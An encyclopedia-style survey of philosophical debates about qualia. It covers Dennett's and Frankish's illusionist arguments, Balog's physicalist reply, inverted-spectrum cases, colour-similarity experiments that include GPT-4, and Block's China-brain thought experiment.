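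Dennett's examples still leave us with much less direct knowledge of qualia than most people assume. Chase needs memory to recognise a taste from one sip to the next, and if surgeons could corrupt his memory of six years ago, they could also corrupt that of six seconds ago. He would then have direct knowledge only of the present moment, and it is hard to say how long that moment lasts or how much anyone could report about it before it was over.

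De Léon also doubts that physiologists would be as helpless as Dennett supposes. He imagines a juggler, Jonas, who keeps 28 balls in the air, identical except in colour. If Jonas's colour qualia came from comparing incoming signals with memories, it is unclear which remembered ball his brain would use for the one in his hand. The colours might change from one catch to the next, and Jonas would notice. Surgery that worked in this way would therefore have different symptoms from surgery that altered only his memories. De Léon admits that nobody can be sure without a model of how the brain makes such comparisons. But we would need the same model to know, as Dennett claims to, that the evidence could never settle the question.

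### Patients who lose colour

Dennett thinks the everyday idea also fails with real patients, and he quotes reports that neurologists published between 1966 and 1980. One patient saw normal colours to the right of centre and only shades of grey to the left. Another could sort colours without error but could not name the ones he saw, and was unaware of this. A third complained that everything looked black or grey. He called a bright red object "a dirty smudgy red", but when he had to guess paler or duller colours, he was right about half the time. A woman woke to find colours looked "drained out", and had to ask her husband what to wear.

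The first patient seems to have lost his colour qualia on the left. But Dennett says nobody tested whether the patient could still sort colours there. Suppose he could. If we judge by his sorting, his qualia are intact, although he says he sees only grey. If we judge by what he says, we rule out in advance what Dennett calls "color-vision hypochondria", in which someone's colour experience is fine but she sincerely complains that it has faded. When Dennett asked philosophers about these cases, some had strong but conflicting opinions, and others didn't know what to say.

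De Léon replies that we form our intuitions about qualia from normal experience, so we shouldn't expect them to cover brain damage, just as we don't expect shoppers to behave as usual when the store is on fire. This excuses the everyday idea of qualia for failing in such cases, and a believer in qualia can add that there may be a fact about what a patient experiences even if we are unsure what it is. But neither reply helps a neurologist decide which test to trust, and Dennett complains that talk of qualia doesn't help her decide either.

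### Why experience seems indescribable

If there are no qualia, Dennett has to explain why there seem to be. He starts with ineffability, using the cry of the osprey as his example. His bird guide describes the cry as a series of short, sharp whistles that sounds annoyed. The description rules out many birds but still fits a wide range of sounds. When he hears an osprey, he thinks "So that's what it sounds like", and seems to have learned something that no description could have told him.

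He explains that he has found a detector in his own nervous system. He doesn't yet know exactly what it detects, or whether it would respond the same way to a cry half an octave higher. For now, he can refer to the property only as the one he detected on that occasion. Dennett compares this to a trick used by the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who tore a Jello box in two so that two people who had never met could identify each other by fitting the halves together. The torn edge is so complicated that the only practical way to specify the shape that fits it is to hold up the other half. If they had cut the box with a razor and a ruler, anyone could have made a matching piece.

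With practice, people can learn to describe what they could once only point to. If you pluck the lowest string of a guitar, you may hear a single, indescribable guitar sound. If you pluck it again while lightly touching it over the octave fret, you hear a purer note an octave higher. When you then pluck the open string again, you can hear that higher note within the original sound. It was there the first time, as part of the pattern of overtones that let you recognise a guitar and not a lute.

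Dennett therefore replaces the traditional properties with milder ones. The properties we detect are hard to describe in practice, but not in principle. They are private only in that people's detectors differ, and ordinary tests can reveal how. We have some authority about which states we are in, but are not infallible. On this account, Chase is wondering whether his taste detectors still respond to the same chemicals as six years ago, and experimenters can investigate that.

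Dennett rejects intrinsicness entirely, and doubts that philosophers know what they mean by it. Many people would say that a ball's redness is intrinsic but its belonging to Tom is not. But whether the ball is red, in the public sense, depends on how it affects normal observers. People who accept this tend to conclude that the intrinsic redness is in the observer's head, because they feel that something has to be intrinsic. Dennett compares them to someone who learns that a banknote is valuable only because other people accept it, and concludes that something else must be valuable in itself. De Léon agrees that "intrinsic" is notoriously difficult to define but does not think this is much of an argument, since many metaphysical terms have the same problem.

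Seager, whom de Léon follows, objects to Dennett's explanation of ineffability. Astronauts sometimes see brief flashes when an energetic particle strikes just a few receptors in the retina. These events carry very little information, yet the look of a flash is as hard to convey as the cry of an osprey. But Dennett has another explanation that fits the flashes better. He suggests that the physical difference between imagining a purple cow and imagining a green one might be a single digit in one of the brain's registers. We could recognise which state we were in but not break it down further, so the difference would seem simple and indescribable.

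After practice with the guitar string, you can describe its sound as containing two notes, but that doesn't explain why each note sounds the way it does. De Léon, drawing on Robert van Gulick, says that we might explain all the relations among the elements of experience without explaining the elements themselves. Nagel expected the same limit for his objective phenomenology. Dennett accepts that there will always be something we can't yet describe, but he denies that this makes anything absolutely indescribable.

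### Does the definition fit anyone?

Nagel, Block and Chalmers do not define qualia by these four properties. Nagel denies that experience is private to one person, Block complains that Dennett defines the word the way an opponent of qualia would, and Chalmers's definition doesn't require qualia to be intrinsic. A later critique, *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997), says that believing in qualia only means believing that perception normally gives rise to particular, subjective sensory qualities. Qualia of this kind might be physical or functional, and we could be wrong about them.

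Dennett expected the objection and discusses a milder definition by Sydney Shoemaker. For Shoemaker, qualia are the "qualitative or phenomenal features" that make experiences resemble and differ from one another qualitatively, rather than in what they represent. Dennett asks what "phenomenal" means here. Two of his visual states may be alike in their physiology, but Shoemaker excludes that similarity because people can't introspect it. The states may also be alike in that both make Dennett think about going to bed. He *can* introspect that similarity, and it has nothing to do with what the states represent, so he asks whether it is a quale. He suspects that "phenomenal" can exclude such cases only by bringing back ineffable, private, directly apprehensible ways that things seem.

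The bedtime example shows that Shoemaker's definition is incomplete, but not that it needs Dennett's four properties. Shoemaker could say that making Dennett think of bed is an *effect* of how a scene looks to him, not part of how it looks. Dennett could then ask what "how it looks" means, and Shoemaker might have only examples to offer. This is awkward, but explaining a word by examples doesn't commit anyone to privacy or ineffability. De Léon adds that a problem with one definition is little evidence against the others. He also notes that Dennett himself introduces qualia much more mildly, as "the ways things seem to us".

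Dennett mainly attacks the everyday idea he thinks lies behind all the definitions of qualia. He considers it so confused that any acceptable version would be too unlike the original to deserve the name. In an endnote, he says that the choice between denying that something exists and explaining what it really is can be more a matter of tactics than of doctrine. A philosopher who thinks qualia are relational states of the brain might therefore disagree with Dennett mainly about whether to keep the word.

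Manzotti and Perconti (2026) revive the argument in *Quining qualia again* and make the restriction explicit. They reject qualia with the four traditional properties but accept that experiences occur and differ in quality, and they concede that contemporary authors may weaken or drop some of the four. They also distinguish two senses of "private". A pain is private in the sense that only the person it occurs in undergoes it. It doesn't follow that other people can't know what kind of pain it is, because she learned to classify her pains partly from them.

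### Reports as data

Dennett calls his method for studying consciousness heterophenomenology, meaning the phenomenology of another person. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) says that good experimenters already practise it. They record what people say about their experiences and work out what these people believe, without assuming that the beliefs are true. He admits that this can be a little creepy, because if you ran into his laboratory to say that the building was on fire, he would write down that you believed it and ask what it was like to think it. A theory of consciousness then has to explain the beliefs, along with everything that we can measure in the person's brain and surroundings.

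He illustrates the method with Roger Shepard's experiments on mental images. Shepard and his students showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether the two showed the same object from different angles. Most people said they mentally rotated one drawing to see if it matched the other. Shepard found that the time they took increased steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees in practised subjects. Zenon Pylyshyn and others soon proposed different explanations of the result. Dennett remarks that Shepard would not have needed the experiment if psychologists simply believed what people say about their own minds.

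Joseph Levine objected that a theory has to account for conscious experiences themselves, not only our judgments about them. Dennett replies that any experiences you didn't believe you had would be as inaccessible to you as to the experimenter. He adds that if you believed you had experiences that you didn't have, scientists would need to explain the belief. The first point won't satisfy someone like Block, who thinks we could use a good overall theory to learn about experiences that nobody can report.

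Chalmers prefers what Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology, which treats people's reports as a guide to their experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. Dennett challenged both men to name an experiment that this approach would allow and his own would not. Chalmers conceded that both approaches can accommodate the same experiments, but said that their interpretations of the results differ. *Heterophenomenology Versus Critical Phenomenology* calls the critical approach commonplace in psychology, and Dennett says the same of his own.

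Dennett's method is neutral about whether people have the experiences they describe, so it can't show that they don't have them. To deny qualia, he also needs to explain how the brain could produce a belief in them if there were none.

### The user illusion

*Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* (Dennett, 2015) offers such an explanation. The sense organs convert light, sound, pressure and chemicals into trains of electrical spikes in nerve cells. The brain combines and compares these signals and uses them to control behaviour, but it never converts them back into colours and sounds. Someone who thinks it must makes the same mistake as Stone Age hunters who watch a film on a DVD player and assume that the disc must contain colours. A military drone could likewise search its video data for red crosses, to avoid firing on ambulances, without projecting the data onto an internal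 screen.

Dennett thinks our natural view that qualia cause our judgments about them is backwards. Someone who stares at a picture of the American flag in inverted colours and then looks away will seem to see a red stripe and judge that there is one, but nothing red has to exist in her brain to cause that judgment. He compares this to finding a baby cute. We think the baby's cuteness makes us want to cuddle it. According to Dennett, we expect to feel that urge, the expectation comes true, and we mistake this for perceiving a property of the baby.

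Colours seem too simple for this treatment, so Dennett imagines a Mr Clapgras, who wakes up with all his emotional responses to colours inverted. He can still name and sort colours, but food looks so disgusting that he has to eat blindfolded. He notices that something is badly wrong, which shows he had expected to feel otherwise. Dennett thinks colours carry many such expectations, which we overlook until something disturbs them. But a believer in qualia can say that Mr Clapgras has the same colour qualia as before and new feelings about them, which is what Chase said about his coffee.

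Dennett also describes a conversation with Block, who had taken a test in which words flashed up to the left or right of a central point. Block said that the words on the left seemed blurry. Dennett asked him whether he had trouble with them because they were blurry, or whether they seemed blurry because he was having trouble. Block admitted that he couldn't tell by introspection. Dennett thinks it highly likely that the difficulty came first. He may be right, but if the difficulty made the words look blurry, the blur was still part of Block's experience.

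Dennett calls the way our minds appear to us the brain's "user-illusion" for itself. A computer desktop has icons that people can click and drag without knowing how the machine works. He thinks the brain has similarly simplified access to its own activities, which would explain why the smell of violets seems to have no parts. He also speculates that much of the simplification comes from our need to tell other people what is going on in our minds.

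The point about conversion works against the inner colours that sense-datum theorists believed in, but less well against Block, who thinks that a quale might be a property of the neural activity itself, so the brain doesn't need to convert that activity into anything else. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, discusses what Block calls "mental paint", meaning properties of an experience that are distinct from the properties it represents. Dennett says that this would be much easier to defend as *virtual* paint. He compares it to the "virtual glue" in TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program. The glue stretches the gaps between words to fill the line, but nothing in the computer is sticky. Virtual paint would do whatever we think qualia do, and would have only the properties it needed for that.

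Dennett notes that Block uses experiments to argue for mental paint and allows that it may be a relational property of neurons. He concludes that Block has abandoned qualia in one traditional sense, as things we can confirm just by attending to our experience. The two therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, but Block still thinks that no account of what an experience does fully captures how it feels, whereas Dennett's virtual paint has no features beyond what it does.

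## Frankish: there is no modest notion of qualia

Many physicalists agree with Dennett that no property of experience is intrinsic, private and impossible to describe. They still think that coffee tastes a certain way to the person drinking it, and that a theory of the brain should explain this. Keith Frankish, a British philosopher who is also a physicalist, argues that they can't hold both views. He thinks that once they give up the strong notion of qualia, all they have left to explain is why people believe in qualia.

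### Classic, diet and zero

In *Quining diet qualia*, Frankish (2012) looks for a description of phenomenal consciousness that every theory could take as its starting point. He distinguishes three notions, which he names after soft drinks:

- Classic qualia are qualitative properties of experience that we can introspect and that are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective.
- Diet qualia are the subjective feel of an experience, or what it is like to have it. Nothing in this notion requires the feel to be intrinsic, ineffable or private.
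- Zero qualia are the properties of an experience that dispose the person who has it to judge that it has classic qualia.

"Classic" here means "full strength", not "original". Frankish used the word "private" when he first drew the distinction in 2007, and later replaced it with "subjective". He uses "intrinsic" to mean roughly what Tye means by "non-representational".

Almost everyone can accept zero qualia. If Dennett's coffee taster judges that no words could capture the taste of his coffee, something about his state leads him to judge this. A dualist can agree and add that something similar would lead a zombie to make the same judgment.

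Diet qualia matter because they seem to give physicalists and dualists common ground. A physicalist typically sets classic qualia aside and says that what needs explaining is what it is like to taste coffee. She then proposes that an experience has this feel because of what it represents, or because the person is aware of having it. Chalmers can accept her starting point, since his own definition of qualia doesn't require them to be intrinsic. Frankish thinks the two disagree about what there is to explain, although they appear to disagree only about how to explain it.

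### What would a modest notion add?

Diet qualia must be more than zero qualia. Suppose an experience makes someone judge that it has classic qualia, but it isn't like anything to have it. A believer in diet qualia will say that the experience lacks a subjective feel. Frankish asks what this feel could be if it isn't intrinsic, ineffable and private. He can see how the properties that make us *judge* that we have feels might lack those three features, but he finds it much harder to see how the feels themselves could.

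A physicalist might answer that diet qualia only *seem* to be intrinsic, ineffable and private. If she means that they dispose us to judge that they have these properties, then they are zero qualia. If she means some further kind of seeming, Frankish again asks what it consists of, and suspects that she has gone back to classic qualia.

She might instead appeal to phenomenal concepts, as Loar does, and say that diet qualia are whatever we recognise when we attend to our experiences. Frankish replies that a concept of "that introspectable something" is not yet a concept of a feel, and that nobody would find it hard to believe that such a something is physical. If the concept is of a feel, she still has to explain how a feel could be physical.

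Frankish thinks theories that identify the feel with some function of the brain don't help either. On one such theory, an experience is conscious because the person perceives it with a kind of inner sense. Frankish agrees that someone who perceived her own brain states this way might well think they had an intrinsic quality. But this would explain why she thought so, not why they had one.

One thought experiment seems to separate feels from judgments. Suppose a drug makes people sincerely report a red quale without the brain activity that usually leads to such reports. We would probably say that the drug had caused a mistake and nobody had experienced red. Frankish accepts that we may want to distinguish unusual causes of a judgment from the usual ones, but he wouldn't describe the usual cases as ones in which people "experience subjective redness". This is a fair answer, because he can draw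 the distinction by the type of brain activity involved.

Frankish's argument challenges defenders of a modest notion of qualia but doesn't prove that there is no such notion. It works best against someone who starts with classic qualia and removes their features one at a time. But a modest definition can also leave open whether qualia have those features, just as people talked about water long before they knew whether it was an element or a compound. Frankish could reply that people had other ways to identify water, such as drinking it and finding it in rivers, whereas nobody can say what identifies a feel apart from the judgments it leads to. Eric Schwitzgebel answers by defining phenomenal consciousness through examples.

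Frankish hasn't persuaded everyone to give up the diet notion. Amy Kind published a short commentary, *Sticking to one's diet* (2012), on his paper, and her 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still introduces qualia as "the qualitative or subjective aspects of experience".

### Three options

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could accept that it was real and add psychic forces to physics. They could accept that it was real but explain it by known forces, such as electromagnetism. Or they could conclude that the person was using a trick, and try to find out how it worked.

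Frankish calls the corresponding views of consciousness radical realism, conservative realism and illusionism. Radical realists think that felt qualities exist and that we can't explain them without major changes to science. They include dualists such as Chalmers, neutral monists and people who think we can't solve the problem. Conservative realists, who include most physicalists, also think that felt qualities exist, but they think something like present-day science can explain them. Illusionists say that experiences only seem to have phenomenal properties. They replace the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining why experiences seem to have them.

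Many conservative realists already accept part of this. They say that feels are real physical properties that introspection misrepresents as ineffable, intrinsic and so on. Frankish calls their view weak illusionism and his own strong illusionism. On the strong view, introspection responds only to "quasi-phenomenal" properties, his later name for zero qualia. Quasi-phenomenal redness is whatever physical property normally makes us represent our experience as having a reddish feel. A weak illusionist who can't say what a feel adds to a quasi-phenomenal property has no reason to call feels real. In the same way, it would be misleading to call psychokinesis real if people could only create the illusion of moving spoons by thought.

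Some opponents of physicalism also think the middle position is untenable. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion if physicalism is true. He also endorses illusionism but rejects physicalism.

### Why think it is an illusion?

Frankish argues against radical realism that we shouldn't rebuild science if smaller changes will do, especially when the main reason for rebuilding it comes from introspection. He also thinks radical realists struggle to explain how a non-physical feel could affect behavior, a difficulty Chalmers acknowledges.

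He then gives positive reasons for illusionism. If we can fully explain why someone believes in UFOs without mentioning UFOs, her belief is no evidence that they exist. Many dualists accept that physical processes can explain everything we say about our experiences. By the same reasoning, what we say is no evidence for non-physical qualia. Chalmers had described this argument in 1996 and admitted its force, although he rejected it. The argument doesn't affect a physicalist who identifies the taste of coffee with a brain state, because that state may well be among the causes of her belief about the taste.

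Another of Frankish's arguments applies to physicalists as well. If a property resists physical explanation and people can detect it from only one perspective, he argues, the simplest hypothesis is that it is an illusion. He therefore treats zombies, Mary and the explanatory gap as evidence for illusionism. He needs only to add that we *could* be wrong about phenomenal properties, since we have to represent such a property to think about it, remember it or report it, and representations can be false. We can check our eyesight by measuring things or looking from another angle, but we have no similar way to check introspection.

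The argument depends largely on whether one-sided access is suspicious. A ghost that only one person could see would be suspicious. But Nagel would expect one-sided access to experience, because he thinks being tied to a point of view is part of what experience is. The argument should have more influence on someone already unsure whether phenomenal properties exist. Frankish is more cautious in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to his critics. He grants that we have a powerful intuition that phenomenal properties are real, but thinks the rational policy is to distrust it and pursue illusionist research, at least while neuroscience is at an early stage.

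Frankish also thinks illusionists can say what consciousness is for. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that evolution shaped the illusion because creatures who seem to themselves to have a magical inner life take more interest in their own existence. He compares the illusion to a wooden object that looks like an impossible triangle from exactly one angle. His proposal offers a reason the illusion might have evolved, but it isn't independent evidence that the illusion exists.

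### What is left of consciousness

Frankish says that people really do see things, hear things and feel pain. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) identifies conscious experience with processes that we can describe entirely by what they do. Every stimulus changes a person's attention, expectations, motivation and emotions, among other things. A burn, for example, makes her pull her hand away, holds her attention and makes her desperate for it to stop. According to Frankish, this whole pattern of reactions is her subjective "take" on the burn.

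He suspects that the brain monitors these patterns and builds simplified models of them, because being able to discuss and manage its own reactions helps a social creature. Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary he approved in September 2025, calls such a model a "reactivity schema". We mistake this rough model of a complicated reaction for direct awareness of a simple quality. The brain also combines the model with what we perceive, so when we look at an apple, the redness appears to be on the apple. Like many visual illusions, this one persists after we stop believing in it.

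The monitoring produces the illusion, but Frankish doesn't think consciousness requires monitoring, so an animal that can't introspect may still have conscious experiences. This fits awkwardly with his 2016 suggestion that illusionists could keep the phrase "what it is like" by taking an experience to be like something for a creature if the creature represents it by introspection. If he still accepts that reading, conscious animals that can't introspect have experiences that are not like anything for them.

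### How much does he deny?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye notes that some passages in Frankish suggest a weaker thesis. When Frankish says that consciousness is a matter of responding to the world in certain ways, he seems to allow qualia in the broad sense and reject only the special, private kind. Tye still concludes that Frankish accepts the strong view overall.

Frankish's recent statements can sound even milder. "We certainly have conscious experiences", he writes in a passage that *Are Feels Real?* quotes, and he adds that it is natural to talk about how they feel. He says he denies only a theory of what these experiences are. He has also changed his account of why phenomenal properties are objectionable. In 2016 he stressed how anomalous they are, but by 2024 he thought the main problem was that they are "irreducibly subjective", meaning that only the subject has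 access to them and no third-person description captures them. Tye could also deny that any properties are subjective in this sense.

Frankish's account of everyday talk about experience seems to have softened too. In 2016 he compared someone who describes the feel of an experience to a theatregoer who says that King Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. There was no anguish on the stage, and she isn't talking about the actor's gestures, so she must be talking about a fiction. But in comments in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, with replies by Tom Clark, he says that talk of feels is a way of gesturing at a pattern of reactions, and that looking for the feel as something separate is like looking for a university apart from its buildings. Universities are real, so on this comparison feels would be real too.

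Frankish still holds the strong thesis. The 2025 summary repeats that no "genuinely qualitative" property remains once we remove the problematic features. He accepts that consciousness exists, but as a set of functions, and he doesn't think those functions give experience any further felt quality. Kammerer, who favours strong illusionism, notes in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024) that on Michael Graziano's and Derk Pereboom's views the difference between weak and strong illusionism is merely verbal. Frankish allows that we could redefine phenomenal properties as the quasi-phenomenal ones, just as scientists kept the word "colour" after deciding that colours depend on the mind. He advises against it because the old word suggests dualism.

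Frankish takes much of this from Dennett, including the comparison with a computer's user illusion. Dennett had also suspected that Shoemaker's milder definition would bring back the traditional properties. Frankish turns this suspicion into a general argument against physicalists who thought they could accept *Quining Qualia* and still have a felt quality to explain. They differ about the strong notion. Dennett considered the everyday idea of qualia hopelessly confused, whereas Frankish said in 2007 that he understood what classic qualia are but not what diet qualia are.

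### Real, physical and misleading

The philosopher Katalin Balog thinks Frankish dismisses the best physicalist alternative too quickly. In *Illusionism's discontent*, she argues that qualia are real physical states, and that we think about them in a way that hides their physical nature. On her view, when someone attends to her pain and thinks "*this* feeling", the pain is part of her thought, and this helps determine what the thought is about. No other concepts work this way. A thought about water contains no water. The concept of an atom is made of atoms, but that isn't why it refers to them.

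This is a version of Loar's reply to the zombie argument. Loar argues that we recognise pain directly, so we can't deduce what pain is like from neuroscience even if pain is a brain state. Having a state is different from analysing it into parts, and doesn't tell us what the state is made of. She concludes that the explanatory gap would exist whether or not physicalism is true, so it isn't evidence of an illusion.

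This also lets her answer Frankish's newer complaint that physicalists must explain how a physical property could be accessible from only one point of view. On her account, science can describe the property completely, and only this way of thinking about it requires having the experience.

Frankish doubts that including a feel in a thought would make the thought about that feel, since putting iron filings into a thought wouldn't make it about iron. Some further mechanism would have to detect the feel and represent it to the rest of the brain, and an illusionist could propose the same mechanism without the feel. Balog could reply that the mechanism needs something to detect, but Frankish says that it detects quasi-phenomenal properties.

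Balog can explain why a brain state that feels like something wouldn't seem to be a brain state. She doesn't explain why any brain state feels like something, and she thinks physicalists should expect that they can't. Frankish concedes that a physicalist who can live with this gap doesn't need illusionism, but says that others "may prefer an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". So far he has only outlined an explanation. Balog thinks our reasons to believe in qualia are stronger than our reasons to believe in physicalism, and says she would give up physicalism if she had to choose.

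## Could two beings function alike and feel differently?

Suppose Balog is right that a pain is a state of the brain. We can still ask which features of that state make it hurt. If it hurts because of its causal role, then anything with a state in that role would be in pain, whatever it was made of. If it hurts because of the neurons and chemicals that carry out the role, a being could function exactly as a person does and feel something different, or nothing. Functionalists think the role is all there is to a quale, so they have to deny that such a being is possible.

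Dennett and Frankish deny that two beings could function alike and feel differently, because on their accounts feeling involves nothing beyond what a person's states do. Nagel leaves the question open, since he wasn't sure that robots could behave like people and feel nothing. Block thinks functional duplicates could differ in what they feel. Chalmers thinks they could differ in some possible world, but not in ours.

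### Inverted colours

John Locke imagined that a violet might produce the same idea in one man's mind that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and tell the flowers apart equally well. Locke thought neither could discover the difference, because "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* entry gives a more exact version. The hues form a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow, and from birth one person sees each hue the way other people see the opposite hue. Ripe tomatoes look to her the way cucumbers look to other people. She learned "red" from tomatoes and fire engines like everyone else, so she uses the word correctly. If she also functions exactly as other people do, functionalism can't explain why her experience of tomatoes differs from theirs.

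Human colours are not symmetrical enough for this simple rotation. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so the inverted person would say that the most vivid things she calls "blue" are lighter than the most vivid things she calls "yellow". People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green, so she would fail to tell apart some bluish reds that look different to everyone else.

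The vision scientist Stephen Palmer described three inversions that avoid the problem about lightness. One swaps only red and green, and another swaps both blue with yellow and black with white. But the unequal number of hues would still reveal the red-green swap. Among other asymmetries, dark blue still looks blue, whereas dark yellow looks brown.

Believers in inversion reply that functionalism is supposed to be true of every possible creature, not only of human beings. Sydney Shoemaker suggests a creature that sees only black, white and grey, since those shades seem easy to reverse. Block suggests people much like us whose colour experience lacks the asymmetries of ours, perhaps through genetic engineering. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon deny that such people are possible, because they think any possible range of sensory qualities must be asymmetrical. They need to show that this holds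 even for hypothetical creatures. Block mostly stipulates that his symmetrical people are possible.

Another objection is that red is intrinsically warm and green intrinsically cool, so a person with red and green swapped would either react differently or have an incoherent experience. Block answers that warmth and coolness could be swapped too, unless colour qualia have some built-in connection with behaviour. Dennett thought they do, because red excites people and blue calms them. Block suspects these effects come from culture, and points out that the only writer Dennett cited for them called the research "relatively second-rate".

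Gibbons (2005), in *Qualia: They're Not What They Seem*, argues that inversion is contradictory when we describe it in ordinary words. Suppose fire hydrants seem to Laverne the way grass seems to Shirley. Both women learned "red" from the same objects, so they mean the same by it, and both are right that hydrants are red. One day they distrust the lighting, and each says only that the hydrants "seem red to me". Neither is lying, and each knows how things seem to her, so the hydrants seem red to both. That means the hydrants seem the same way to both, which contradicts the original supposition.

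Gibbons doesn't assume functionalism. Block can accept the argument because he distinguishes a quale from the way a thing seems, but Gibbons thinks this weakens the case for inverted qualia. Gibbons argues that when people first hear about inverted colours and find them possible, they are thinking about how things seem. If that thought is contradictory, it is poor evidence for a very similar thought about qualia. Gibbons seems right about the words "seem red", which we all learn from public objects. But people who find inversion possible may not be relying on those words. They may be imagining the look of grass while they imagine facing a red hydrant.

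Block also offers physicalists a reason to take inversion seriously. Red things might cause one pattern of activity in Ann's visual cortex and green things another, while in Ben's the patterns are reversed. If qualia depend on that local activity, Ann's and Ben's experiences are inverted. A functionalist will say that qualia depend on a wider brain state, which includes the tendency to group what one sees with blood or with grass. In that case, Ann and Ben have the same experience of red, but their brains produce it in different ways. Block admits that a believer in inversion is "stymied" here. Believers usually stress that nobody can explain how the brain gives rise to experience, so they can hardly insist that it depends on one small area.

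There may be people like Ann and Ben. According to the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, genetics predicts that a few men inherit both common forms of red-green colour-blindness, so that the pigments in two kinds of cone in their eyes are swapped. Such men would sort and name colours more or less normally. We still wouldn't know how tomatoes look to them, because their brains might have adjusted to the swapped signals as they grew up.

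Block then considers one person over time. Someone with normal vision has colour-inverting devices put in her retinas, and tomatoes now look to her the way green apples used to. She slowly adapts and calls tomatoes red without having to think, although she remembers that they once looked different. Then amnesia destroys those memories. She now functions as she did at the start, yet her experience is arguably inverted. This case has an advantage over Locke's because she can report the change herself until the amnesia. Block thinks the weakest point is her adaptation. All her reactions to tomatoes have changed back, so a functionalist can doubt that tomatoes still look inverted to her, just as Dennett doubted that Chase's coffee could keep its taste once he had come to dislike it.

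### Small differences between normal people

Block (2007) later argued, in *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, that the case for qualia doesn't need two people who behave exactly alike. He starts with Wittgenstein, who saw nothing wrong with someone announcing one day that red things had started to look blue to him, but rejected the idea that part of mankind has always had a different sensation of red from the rest without anyone knowing. Block argues that anyone who accepts the first idea can't consistently rule out the second. He uses "qualia" here to mean the contents of experience that ordinary language can't fully express, a narrower definition than the one he gave in 1995.

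When experimenters ask people with normal colour vision for a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish, some choose light with a wavelength of about 490 nanometres and others choose light nearer 520. The same light can therefore look pure green to one person and slightly blue to another. In *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra*, Block (1999) says there is reason to believe that colour experiences are shifted between people of different gender, race or age. He thinks these shifts can be used to make some of the same philosophical points as an inverted spectrum, though they are less dramatic.

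The experiments make it likely that two people who both call a leaf green have slightly different experiences of it. But these people do not function alike, since they give different answers in the experiments that detect the difference. A functionalist can say that the difference in feel is a difference in function, which the word "green" is too coarse to reveal.

### Matching colours without their names

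An inversion that changes which colours look alike should show up in people's judgments of similarity. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in these judgments by asking people to rate how similar pairs of colours looked. The 93 colours they used make 4,278 pairs, so they pooled the ratings of many participants.

Kawakita and colleagues did not assume, as most comparisons of this kind do, that one group's red corresponds to the other group's red. They gave an algorithm a table of colour similarities from each group, with the colours unlabelled, and it searched for the pairing that made the two tables fit best. When both groups had typical colour vision, the algorithm correctly matched the colours of one group with the same colours in the other. It could not match the colours of colour-blind participants with those of participants with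 typical vision.

This is good evidence against a widespread inversion of the simple kind. If half of one group had red and green swapped, and judged similarity by how the colours looked to them, the asymmetries should have made the match worse. A rare inversion could still go undetected in the pooled ratings. The method also compares only relations, so someone whose experiences were entirely unlike ours, but who rated every pair as we do, would match perfectly.

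In a related 2024 study, Kawakita and colleagues applied the same method to similarity ratings of the 93 colours from GPT-4, a language model, and found that its ratings aligned closely with those of people with typical vision. Either GPT-4 had experiences of colour, which few people believe, or a system can match our pattern of similarities without the experiences. Some researchers hope to define each quale by its relations to all the others. They would need to add that the relations hold between experiences, and similarity ratings can't establish that.

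### A nation that works like a brain

Inversion assumes that both beings feel something. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block described a functional duplicate that seems to feel nothing. He imagined that the government of China gives each of its billion people a two-way radio that connects them to one another and to an artificial body with no brain. Each person does the job of a small part of a brain by following a simple rule about which signals to send when certain signals arrive. For an hour, the body behaves as a human being would, and for the same functional reasons. If someone treads on its foot, people across the country exchange signals and the body says "ouch". Block found it hard to believe that the system feels pain.

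Hilary Putnam had already proposed that a system can't be in pain if its parts can, which would exclude the case. Block replied by imagining tiny aliens who build spaceships that behave just like elementary particles. A visitor to their region of space eats food made of these ships until his whole body consists of them. We wouldn't conclude that he had stopped being conscious.

William Lycan thought our size misleads us, because we are so small beside the nation that we notice only individual people with radios. A creature the size of a neuron inside a human head would see cells exchanging chemicals and might be just as sure that nobody in there was in pain. Lycan also proposed that a mental state must have the right evolutionary purpose and involve details of physiology, which would exclude cases such as a national economy that happened to share our organisation. Block objects that if the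 definition of pain includes human physiology, it won't apply to other creatures that feel pain, and that a functionalism tied to one kind of hardware is "functionalism in name only".

Chalmers makes a point similar to Lycan's. It is hard to see how a hundred billion neurons could produce experience, yet they do. These replies give us good reason to distrust our first reaction that the nation feels no pain, but no reason to think that it does.

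Shoemaker did offer such a reason in *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975). Pain normally makes a person believe that she is in pain, so producing this belief is part of its causal role. A full functional duplicate must therefore have a state that produces the same belief. Suppose this state could play the whole role without feeling like anything. Then whether a pain feels like anything would make no difference to what anyone believes about her own pains, and nobody could know by introspection that her pains feel like something. Shoemaker assumed that we do know this, so he concluded that such a state is impossible.

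Shoemaker still thought that inverted qualia are possible. His argument shows at most that a duplicate's experiences must have *some* feel. It doesn't show which one, because a person with inverted colours also has beliefs about her experiences, and those beliefs are about qualities she really has. On his view, functionalists can define what it is to have qualia, but not the look of red.

In 1980 Block answered Shoemaker's claim that the feel would make no difference. He argued that a feel can make a difference in us even if something else plays the same role in another being, and he again compared experience to the water in a hydraulic computer. The hurting could cause my belief that I am in pain, while some other property of the nation's state causes the corresponding belief there. But then how can I tell that my own belief comes from a feel and not from a substitute? Chalmers faces the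 same awkward question when he discusses his zombie twin.

### Replacing neurons with silicon

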